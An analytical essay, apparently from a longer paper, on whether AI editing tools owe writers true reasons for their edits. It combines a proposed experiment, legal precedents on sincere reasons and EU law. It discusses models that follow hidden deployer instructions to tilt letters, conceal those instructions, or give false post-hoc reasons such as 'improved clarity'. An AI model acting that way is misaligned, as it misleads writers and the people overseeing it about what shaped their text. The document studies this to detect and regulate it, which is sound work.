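Researchers could collect 200 short letters about a proposed merger, some for it and some against, and have a model edit each one for clarity. The model would also receive an instruction that the letter's writer couldn't see. In half of the runs, it would be told to make the letter slightly more favorable to the merger, and in the other half, to use American spelling. The researchers would run every letter several times with each instruction to separate the instruction's effect from chance.

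People who didn't know which instruction the model had received would then rate the position of each edited letter. The tilt would be the difference between the average ratings for the two versions. If there is no tilt, the instruction had no effect and the model has nothing to disclose.

The researchers would next ask the model why it made each change. They would grade separately whether the reason disclosed the direction of the tilt and whether it disclosed the instruction, as in these invented answers:

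| Reason for the change | Discloses the direction? | Discloses the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| "I made the sentence clearer." | No | No |
| "I made the letter more supportive of the merger." | Yes | No |
| "My instructions were to favor the merger." | Yes | Yes |

The main result would be how often the model disclosed the hidden instruction when that instruction caused a change. But some changes in favor of the merger would have happened without it. Suppose the model makes 400 such changes with the hidden instruction and 100 in the same number of runs with the spelling instruction. The hidden instruction then accounts for roughly 300 of the 400. If the model mentions the instruction when explaining 60 of the 400, it has disclosed the real cause of at most 20% of those 300.

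The spelling runs would also detect false reports of a hidden political instruction. A model that attributed every change to such an instruction would get a perfect disclosure score, but its explanation would be false in the spelling runs, where no such instruction existed. Ferrara used a similar check to detect models that report an alteration whether or not there is one.

The researchers could also compare the editor with a second model that sees only the original and edited letters. If the second model guessed the tilt as well as the editor explained it, the editor's explanations would add little to what an outsider could work out. The researchers should vary their questions too. Most writers would ask an open question such as "Why did you change this?", but "Did any instruction besides mine affect this change?" might get more truthful answers. If it did, a company could have its tool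 ask that question automatically.

To test whether a model can report its habits as well as its instructions, researchers could train a bias into it instead of stating the bias in the prompt. Atkinson and colleagues did something similar with their fictional characters. The model would then have no instruction to quote, so an accurate explanation would be better evidence that it could report its own habits.

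### Hiding an instruction or failing to report it

A model might leave an instruction out of its explanation because the deployer told it to keep its instructions confidential. The writer would get the same uninformative reason as from a model that couldn't identify the cause of an edit. The deployer could fix the first problem by removing the confidentiality requirement, but a model that can't identify the cause would need better training or an outside check.

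Researchers could tell inability from concealment by running the test three times: with no mention of confidentiality, with an order to keep the instructions secret, and with explicit permission to reveal them. If the model disclosed the instruction 80% of the time with permission and 5% under the order, it could identify the cause but was concealing it. If it disclosed the instruction about 10% of the time in every version, inability would be more likely, although earlier training might have made the model reluctant to discuss its instructions at all. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting either.

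A model with a confidential instruction could answer that it can't share the reason for a change, without inventing a false one. That answer would at least warn the writer that something other than their request might have affected the text. If the model answered "improved clarity" instead, nothing would prompt the writer to look further. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately from false reasons.

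## Whether a stated reason must be the real reason

The evidence that models often misreport what influenced them supports an objection to any duty to explain edits:

1. A reason helps a writer only if it is the real reason for the edit.
2. Language models often give reasons that are not the real ones.
3. A duty to give reasons would therefore often give writers false assurance.

The measured rates of unfaithfulness make premise 2 plausible, although none of them come from edits. Premise 1 is intuitive but ambiguous, because the "real" reason for a decision could be whatever caused it, a reason the decision maker believes in, or the reason they officially relied on at the time. Suppose a housing officer takes a dislike to an applicant, notices a missed deadline, sincerely concludes that it justifies a refusal, and says so in the letter. The deadline is the reason the officer believes in and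 relied on, but the dislike may have caused the refusal, a possibility courts rarely investigate.

### A reason invented for the census

The best legal support for Premise 1 is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding, which could make the count less accurate.

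A majority of the Court found nothing wrong with this as an argument, and held that Ross had weighed the evidence and explained the choice reasonably. But internal documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in the Voting Rights Act. Ross's policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, and thought the task was to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before anyone contacted the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.

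The Court voted five to four to send the decision back to the department. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only justice in both majorities, wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". An adequate justification was not enough if it had nothing to do with the decision.

The ruling is still much weaker than premise 1. Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated political reasons alongside their stated ones, and that judges should not normally investigate motives. Ross lost because his only stated reason seemed to have played no real part in his decision. Establishing this took more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy could now allege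 bad motives and demand a similar search.

A deployer that decided to soften criticism of a sponsor and then asked its staff for a reason users would accept would be in much the same position as Ross. Its staff might leave similar emails. A model's internal calculations leave no record as readable as emails, so proving that the model had contrived its reason would be much harder.

### The reason on the record

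American courts more often ask whether an agency is relying on the reason it gave when it acted. The requirement that it do so comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganize the company. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, although other preferred shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

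The Court concluded that the earlier cases did not go that far. The Commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization. This argument might have justified the order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it at the time.

The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result with a new explanation, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in 1943, had complained that the Court was only requiring the Commission "to use more words". He had a point, since the managers lost either way. But the first ruling meant that the Commission had to take responsibility for the policy itself rather than leave that to its lawyers. The rule did not test the commissioners' private motives, so it would not have exposed any dislike of the managers.

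The rule is also unusual. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and can affirm a lower court's judgment even when that court gave the wrong reasons. The 1943 opinion explains that agencies are different because an appeals court can't make a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency. When a lower court gives the wrong reasons, the appeals court can answer the legal question itself, so it would be wasteful to send the case back for the same result.

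The same reasoning suggests that the writer may improve on the stated reason for an edit, because the choice of words belongs to the writer. If a tool changes "causes" to "may cause" and gives a poor reason, the writer can keep the change for a better one, as an appeals court can affirm a judgment on other grounds. The company has a weaker claim to substitute a better reason when it is defending a change that the writer rejected or never saw.

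English courts can reject reasons given after a decision, even when an official swears they are the true ones. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), an applicant who had moved from Greece asked for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check the applicant's account, got no reply and refused. In court, the council produced a statement that its refusal letter had not given the true reason, and that it had really refused because the applicant had somewhere to live in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. It said late evidence should generally offer "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

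If the council's statement was accurate, the court disregarded the real reason and judged the council on one that had not influenced its decision. That is hard to reconcile with premise 1. *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) describes the rule as one side of a bargain. Courts rarely hear witnesses in these cases, so they usually accept the authority's version of the facts, and in return the authority has to stand by its formal record.

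A reason given late can remain in doubt even when the person giving it is honest. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) describes a case about London firefighters who had used their positions for private gain. Their employer dismissed them, but a government minister substituted lesser penalties, citing little more than "the interests of justice". The government gave fuller reasons a year after the decisions. The judge did not doubt the witness's honesty, but could not be sure that these had been the reasons, because there was no record of them from the time.

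Judges do accept some late reasons. They consider whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, how long the delay was, and whether the authority gave the new reasons in ordinary correspondence or only after a lawsuit began. In 2001 the same judge had accepted, with some hesitation, a later letter from Chelsea College of Art and Design explaining why it had rejected a student's complaint about grades.

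A model asked to explain an edit it made days earlier normally has no memory of making it. Unless the deployer has saved the draft and the instructions, the model can only look at the result and suggest a reason. A reason saved with the edit might still not be the real one, but the deployer could not quietly replace it after the writer complained.

### What judges have to believe

Judges don't have to prove that the arguments in their opinions are what persuaded them. The legal realists thought the arguments often weren't. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described thinking over a case until he had a hunch about the right result, then working out the legal argument.

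Even if Hutcheson's method is common, writing the opinion can affect the result. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks cites Schauer's observation that judges sometimes say of a decision that "it won't write", meaning that the reasons for it would not survive public explanation. The judge may then have to reconsider the hunch. An editing tool could likewise discard any edit that lacked a good reason. But a fluent model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so this would work only if a person or a separate program checked the reasons.

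Scholars disagree about whether judges should at least believe the reasons they publish. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) argues that they should and responds to an objection from the legal philosopher Martin Golding. Golding thinks it is unfortunate if a judge doesn't believe the stated reasons, but that whether the decision is justified depends on how good the reasoning is, just as a mathematical proof is no less valid if its author doubts it.

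Schwartzman replies that judges are more likely to give good reasons if they believe them. This seems right, but it makes sincerity only a rough sign of good reasoning, which a reader who can assess the reasoning directly doesn't need. Schwartzman's stronger reply is that if the published reasons are not the judge's own, nobody can challenge the grounds on which the judge actually decided.

An AI tool might cite weak evidence as its reason for softening a writer's medical claim when it was actually following an instruction from the deployer's lawyers. If the writer finds a better study and restores the claim, the tool will soften it again, because the edit never depended on the evidence.

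Schwartzman's requirement for judges is nevertheless weaker than premise 1. Judges must state at least one reason that they believe is sufficient, and must not assert reasons they don't believe. They can keep other reasons to themselves. In one of Schwartzman's examples, three judges agree on the result of a case, and the one writing the opinion sees two sufficient reasons for it. The other two judges reject the reason the writer finds more compelling, so the opinion gives only the other reason, but it is still sincere. People can also be sincere while being wrong about their own minds.

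Other positions in the debate also allow judges to leave things out. In "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), David Shapiro argued that candor restrains judges' power, but the problem he identified was judges writing things they don't believe. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Fallon argues that judges owe readers arguments they think valid, presented intelligibly and without deliberate deception. He treats disclosing the moral and political views that influenced them as an ideal, and failing to do so normally breaches no duty, even if those views decided the case.

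Stated reasons can be useful even if the person giving them doesn't believe them. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Cohen calls giving reasons "an efficient tool for supervision within the judicial hierarchy" (quoted in Deeks). A higher court can find a legal error in an opinion whether or not the judge who wrote it was sincere.

Krotoszynski (2022) expects more sincerity from federal judges than from politicians, because judges serve for life and never face voters. The people who write an editing tool's instructions don't face voters either, though they can lose customers.

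Sincerity is an awkward standard for a language model because it is unclear whether a model believes anything it writes. The rule against misleading people is easier to apply. Schwartzman repeats a story about Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them. The explanation "I made the sentence clearer" could mislead in the same way, even if it were true, if the tool had also made the sentence more favorable to a merger.

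### People misreport their motives too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives a well-known reason to doubt people's explanations of their own choices. It describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

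Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain themselves using general beliefs about what influences behavior. In several studies, observers who only guessed what had influenced a person gave much the same answers as the person did. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that an explanation of one model's behavior is nearly as useful when a different model gives it.

People will even explain choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and some justified the choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

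A later experiment, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), is closer to what happened with the merger letter. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral questions. A trick with the paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that each person's answers supported the opposite view. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. A writer who reads a reversed letter might therefore overlook the change and, if asked, sincerely give reasons for the opinion in it.

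Defenders of AI explanations could argue that it is unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. This is a good reply to premise 1 if the premise is meant as a general rule. If a reason were useless unless someone had verified that it caused the decision, most human explanations would be useless too.

But the comparison doesn't show that a model's reasons deserve the trust people give to a judge's. People rely on a judge's opinion, unlike a shopper's explanation for choosing a pair of stockings, partly because both sides argued beforehand, the evidence is on file, a higher court can reverse the result, and lawyers will quote the opinion back to the judge in later cases. None of these checks requires the judge to have unusual insight into their own mind. Human self-deception is therefore a reason to add such checks to editing tools, most of which have nothing similar.

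Judges have different blind spots, so one judge's colleagues may catch a bias that the judge can't see. But when millions of people use the same model, they may all get the same mistaken explanation.

### Reasons a writer can check

Premise 1 is true of some statements about an edit and false of others, depending on what the writer needs to verify.

Suppose a writer types "The list of errors are long" and the tool changes "are" to "is", explaining that the verb should agree with its subject. The writer can see that the subject is "list". The reason is good even if it had nothing to do with the edit, so it doesn't matter whether the model applied a rule of grammar, imitated similar sentences from its training or followed the deployer's style guide.

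When an AI system tells a writer "I did not change your position to suit a sponsor", it is making a claim about the process behind its edits. The writer could compare the two versions to see whether the position had changed, but not to find out why. The statement is therefore useful only if it accurately describes that process. A false statement is worse than silence because it discourages the writer from looking further.

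| Statement about an edit | Where the writer can check it | Does the cause of the edit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "The verb should agree with its subject" | In the sentence | No |
| "The study found only a correlation" | In the study | Not for deciding whether to keep the edit |
| "Officials prefer polite letters" | In research or experience, if the writer has any | Not for deciding whether to keep the edit, but the writer may have to take the claim on trust |
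| "No sponsor influenced this change" | Nowhere in the text | Yes |

Many stated reasons make claims about both the content and the tool. "I softened this because the study found only a correlation" describes what the study found and why the tool made the change. A writer who looks up the study can confirm the claim about the study, but may then believe the claim about the tool as well. A tool could avoid this by leaving out "I" and "because" and phrasing the reason as a copyeditor's query, which makes no claim about how the tool works and so can't misrepresent it.

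This helps less when the writer can't judge the justification either, as with many of the non-native speakers. They can still ask a fluent friend whether a phrase sounds rude.

A sound justification also does not explain why the tool corrected that sentence and not another. Enforcing the Voting Rights Act was a respectable reason for a citizenship question, but it did not explain why Ross wanted one. Similarly, a tool could correct real faults in every letter that criticized its sponsor and leave the same faults in letters of praise. Each critic would get a good reason for the correction but would not see the bias.

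### Causes the company can disclose

If Antell's suspicion about the merger letter was right, a line in the tool's instructions caused the letter's ending. The campaign or its vendor could have told users, without asking the model, "We instruct the tool to end every letter by asking the attorney general to drop his opposition." That is a claim about process, but an investigator could compare it with the instructions on file, much as lawyers compared Ross's account with the department's documents. If users had asked the model about the same ending, its answer might have been that a letter needs a clear request, which is true of letters in general but doesn't justify this ending.

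If no instruction called for the invented memory of unemployment, the company would have to investigate, for example by running the tool many times with and without the question about lost work. Until then, it could honestly say only that it didn't know.

X's guideline for Grok shows that even an accurate disclosure may not be enough. If X had told users that it instructs Grok to be objective, the statement would have been literally true but, like Athanasius's answer, unhelpful. The useful explanation came from outside researchers who tested the guideline's effect, and X could have run the same experiment.

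In both cases, premise 2 matters less than it appears, because the company doesn't have to rely on the model's reports about itself. The objection is therefore strongest against using those reports as evidence that the model is neutral, and it doesn't defeat a duty that falls on the company. The objection is harder to answer when a bias comes from training, because there is no instruction to publish. The company could still report that its tool tends to make posts about feminism more favorable, but might be unable to say whether that tendency caused a particular edit.

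### Whether a model's reason commits it to anything

On Schauer's account, a reason covers more cases than the one it supports, so it can be useful even if it did not cause the original decision. A judge who decides on a hunch and then cites a rule has still published the rule. Lawyers will quote it in the next case, and it may settle a dispute about which the judge has no hunch.

These commitments don't need to be public. Deeks gives the example of a president who decides not to order an attack on a member of the militant group al-Shabaab because the relevant statute doesn't cover the group. The public may never see the reasoning, but officials who have seen it will expect the same decision about the next member, and a president who changed course might face political consequences. The constraint works because somebody remembers the reason and can object when the president ignores it.

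Suppose an editing model that starts afresh with each user tells an opponent of a merger that it removed a figure for job losses because the letter gave no source. That reason applies equally to an unsourced figure for jobs saved. To test whether the model acts on it, the company providing the model could prepare 100 letters against the merger and 100 in favor, matched for length and tone, each with one unsourced figure. Say the model removes 90 of the figures from the letters against and 30 from those in favor. All 120 removals have a sound justification, but the stated rule can't be the whole explanation, because a model following only that rule would have removed the other 80 figures too.

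The result would not prove that anyone intended to favor the merger, since training might have made one kind of figure look more familiar than the other. But the company, like an official who gives a reason and then treats two cafés differently, would have to identify a relevant difference, change how the tool behaves, or stop giving that reason. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because a new version might give the same reason while following a different pattern.

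Copyeditors handle a smaller version of this problem with a style sheet, a running list of their decisions about a book. If they change "e-mail" to "email" on page 3, they can consult the list and make the same change on page 200, and the author can dispute the decision once for the whole book. A tool could keep a similar list of changes, and the reasons for them, for each writer. The list would help the tool treat "causes" the same way throughout a report, but it would not show the writer how the tool had treated a drug company's press release. Only someone with access to both texts could check that.

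## What current law requires when software changes a user's content

The European Union already requires some private companies to give people reasons, as public bodies must. The rules that come closest to a duty to explain edits are Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry other people's content; Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; and Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI edits more directly but requires a mark rather than a reason. Authors also have an older right to object to harmful changes to their work.

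| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Does it cover an AI edit? | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A hosting service owes reasons to a user whose content it restricts | Perhaps, if the edit removes something for breaking the law or the service's rules | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An organization owes a person an explanation of a significant automated decision | Rarely | Yes |
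| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer owes an explanation to a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system | Hardly ever | Formally yes, but the rules it relies on start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | A provider must mark AI text, mainly for the benefit of readers | Yes, if the edit changes the text substantially | Yes |
| Right of integrity | Anyone who alters a work must not distort it in a way that harms the author's reputation | Sometimes | Yes, through national laws |

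### Reasons for restricting a post

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. These include social networks and probably online word processors that keep users' documents. Under the final text from the Council of the EU, a service must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, hides or demotes a post, cuts off payments, or suspends an account. It doesn't have to give one to senders of deceptive bulk advertising or to users whose contact details it doesn't have.

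If a forum deleted a comment that called a landlord a parasite, it would have to tell the user which rule the comment broke and why, and what facts it relied on. It would also have to say whether software had found the comment or decided to delete it, and how the user could challenge the decision.

All but the smallest platforms must then let users complain for free for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide those complaints. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't impose its decision on either side.

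### A public database of reasons

Platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which the Commission launched in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary, because companies' earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. The database is also the best available evidence of what happens when companies have to give reasons for millions of small decisions a day.

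*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found little improvement. Platforms' average use of one vague category, "scope of platform service", fell only from 42.7% to 41.0%. This category covers matters as different as nudity, age limits and banned goods. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok left every optional field blank.

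Some of the statements were false or hard to believe. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements, about 0.1% of that day's total, in which it claimed to have moderated posts before users published them. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions without automation or delay, even though most of them concerned synthetic media, which is difficult to find by hand. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded none in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

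Specific statements were much more useful. When LinkedIn suddenly moderated a large number of comments in September 2024, it put them in the category for harm to civic debate or elections. Tessa and colleagues could therefore connect the surge to election misinformation that users had posted about 45 days earlier. They could not explain a similar surge at Facebook, because Facebook cited only a general section of Meta's terms in its statements.

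The database's design may be partly to blame. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements rely on a platform's own terms rather than on a law. They point out that a post breaking a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either the specific category or "other violation". The database also omits the posts for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't compare a reason with the content. The affected user can, so even a vague statement is slightly more useful to them than to a researcher.

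Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark for precision. An equally loose duty for editing tools could produce billions of statements that say "improved clarity".

### When a rewrite counts as a restriction

Article 17 may not cover rewriting at all, because its list of restrictions doesn't include changing a user's words. It also applies only when the service acts because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. A writer who clicks Rewrite has asked for the change, so the service hasn't imposed a restriction. Users didn't ask for Instagram's generated headlines, but the headlines left the posts visible and intact, and Instagram did not accuse Sam Chapman of breaking a rule by writing about Bloomhunter.

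Some rewrites could still qualify, because the list includes "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information", and a phrase could be such an item. Suppose a platform's terms forbid insults, so its software changes "The mayor is a liar who hid the report" to "The mayor hid the report". The platform has removed part of a user's content for breaking its terms, so the user could reasonably demand a statement of reasons.

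If the platform made the same change to improve readability, Article 17 would not require it to give the user a reason, even though the user would lose the same accusation. A platform could therefore avoid this duty by presenting its edits as improvements, which is probably how most companies would describe them anyway.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization can make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights have applied since 2018. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change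 them, and the official text on EUR-Lex provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must include. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer might not be able to pay. The agency said trade secrecy prevented it from fully explaining the assessment.

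The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company could not meet this requirement just by providing a complex formula, but it might do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

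The word "actually" means the explanation must be causal. A reason that a language model invented after the decision would not meet this standard, however convincing it was. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles tests in which researchers edit a text and check whether the model's answer changes.

Most AI edits don't meet this standard because they aren't significant decisions about the writer. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities give examples of such decisions, including refusing someone credit, a job or health care. Changing "causes" to "may cause" in a draft has no comparable effect. Even a badly distorted letter usually affects what other people think of the writer without deciding anything about them. And if the writer reviews the text before sending it, the final decision wasn't made by software alone.

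The tenant whose complaint about a sick child became "concerns about damp" might have a better case if the housing office's software used the shortened complaint to rank repairs and staff simply followed the ranking. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that an automatic credit score can itself be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The tenant could argue that the ranking was a decision too, and ask how the software had treated the illness. It would be harder to argue that the shortened text alone was a decision, because it only reports what the tenant wrote and doesn't evaluate the tenant as a credit score would.

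The GDPR may be more useful for finding out what changed than why. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A writer's draft and the edited version would often count too, especially if they describe the writer's own life. If the company had kept both, the writer could request copies and compare them to see what changed. If it still held an invented memory of unemployment, the writer could ask for a correction. Neither right would require the company to explain why its tool added it.

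### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. The right applies only if the decision relies on a high-risk system from Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

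Editing tools will rarely qualify as high-risk. Recital 53, one of the passages that explain the Act's aims, uses them as an example of lower risk. It describes software that improves the language of an existing document, for instance by making the tone more professional or matching a brand's messaging. Such software can escape the high-risk rules even if people use it in one of the sensitive areas. But models reversed a post's position in the experiments, so the legislators' apparent assumption that editing only polishes a text looks too optimistic.

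Suppose a university uses AI to score applicants' essays and rejects someone because of a low score. The university could owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. But if a Rewrite button had weakened the essay beforehand, the company behind the button would owe no explanation, even if the rewrite affected the outcome just as much, because the company did not decide whether to admit the applicant.

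It is also unclear whether people can use the right yet. The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that they don't change the start dates of obligations they don't address. Article 86 is not among the changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

However, the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. A company could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then because none legally count as high-risk. An affected person could reply that Annex III already lists them. Even if the affected person is right, deployers may not know enough to explain their decisions. As the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, they rely on providers' instructions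 for that information, and the duty to supply those instructions also starts in December 2027. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

### Marking AI text

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate or alter text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as AI output. Systems that assist with "standard editing" are exempt, as are systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

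The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), which don't bind the courts, distinguish standard editing from changes that require marking. Standard editing includes grammar correction, spellchecking and minor polishing. Editing is no longer standard when material changes affect the text's "meaning, style or intent". Summaries need marking, as do rewrites that go beyond minor stylistic correction. Translations don't, even though they replace every word, so the amount of changed text doesn't determine whether marking is required.

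Under these guidelines, a comma correction is exempt unless it changes the sentence's meaning. Changing "causes" to "may cause" is more than a grammar correction because it weakens the claim, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the change was substantial. A Friendly rewrite that keeps the meaning is a borderline case. The guidelines' definition suggests that a material change of style is enough to require marking, but their example describes a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning". Reversing the conclusion of a user's letter is clearly a substantial change.

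Many tools can make both minor and substantial edits, and the Commission says only the substantial ones need marking. The provider therefore needs a way to tell them apart. A model that misses the sarcasm in a post may reverse the post's meaning and classify the change as minor. Marking every edit would avoid this mistake, but the marks would then not help anyone find the substantial edits.

The mark is mainly a notice to people who come across the finished text. Under the guidelines, providers don't have to keep a full history of a text's modifications. If the merger letter had carried the mark, Bonta's office could have discovered that AI had written it, but not that Antell had asked for the opposite. Antell already knew that software had prepared the letter and would have learned nothing new from the mark.

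A separate part of Article 50 can place a duty on the writer. It requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Under the Act, deployers include anyone who uses an AI system professionally under their own authority, so a freelance journalist with a rewriting tool could be one. The journalist would then have to make this disclosure unless someone competent had reviewed the substance of the article and a person or organization had taken editorial responsibility for it.

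The Commission says that a review limited to grammar doesn't qualify for this exception, and that the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. An editor who approves an article and then clicks Rewrite would have to review the new version or label it. Someone who uses Rewrite on a letter to a public official probably doesn't have to review or label it, because the guidelines don't treat private correspondence as published.

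Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, and that deadline has just passed.

### Whether biased edits are legal

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that biased AI edits are a problem but "still legal" in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test them, but it is unclear whether they must test for political lean or disclose it. Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections, but a button for improving posts is not intended for that. Providers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these include biased edits.

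They have similar doubts about the DSA, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. They also question whether the EU will enforce its technology laws against companies that oppose them. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

They are probably right that these laws give an individual writer little protection against a biased edit, but their reading of the DSA seems too narrow. They argue that biased text doesn't amount to a human rights violation, or to disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. But the DSA also counts negative effects on civic debate as a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines describe these effects as arising "including through disinformation", which implies they can arise in other ways.

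If a large platform's tool behaved like Gemma, which reversed most of the test posts against feminism, the platform would struggle to argue that the tool had no foreseeable effect on public debate. It could still argue that nobody has shown how such edits affect real users, and Tsirtsis and colleagues agree that this needs more research. If the platform did have to assess the risk, it would answer to regulators and auditors, but it would not have to tell each writer why the tool had changed their post.

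### The author's right of integrity

Copyright law is based on the writer's connection to the text, so it can apply without a significant decision about the writer. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of their work that would harm their honor or reputation. This right of integrity is one of an author's moral rights, which authors can keep even after selling their copyright.

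The text has to be original enough to count as a work, but it can be short. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words could qualify if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Antell typed fourteen words, but a simple message of thanks might not be creative enough.

The right of integrity, which lets authors object to changes to their work, is most useful against silent edits and platform changes, because a writer who requests a rewrite has agreed to at least some alterations. Harm can also be difficult to show. An advertisement in a developer's text might damage their reputation, but a slightly softer verb probably wouldn't. French authors can object without proving such harm, whereas British authors must prove it and can waive the right in writing.

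British law also protects people from having someone else's words attributed to them. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), a newspaper turned an interview with the singer Dorothy Squires into a first-person article under her name. Squires won damages for false attribution as well as libel. The merger letter did something similar with Antell's fourteen words, but it was still a draft. If Antell had sent it, the campaign could have argued that Antell had adopted its words.

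A successful claim can stop a distorted version from circulating or win the author compensation. It does not entitle the author to an explanation.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 17 of the DSA or Article 22 of the GDPR. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't impose a similar duty on companies that edit text. The moral rights in the federal copyright statute cover only certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures.

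A 2021 Florida law covered a platform's rewrite of a user's post more clearly than Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act does. It defined "censor" to include editing or altering a post, and required large social media platforms to send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, and an appeals court agreed that the burden of explaining so many decisions probably violated the platforms' freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller analysis without settling that question.

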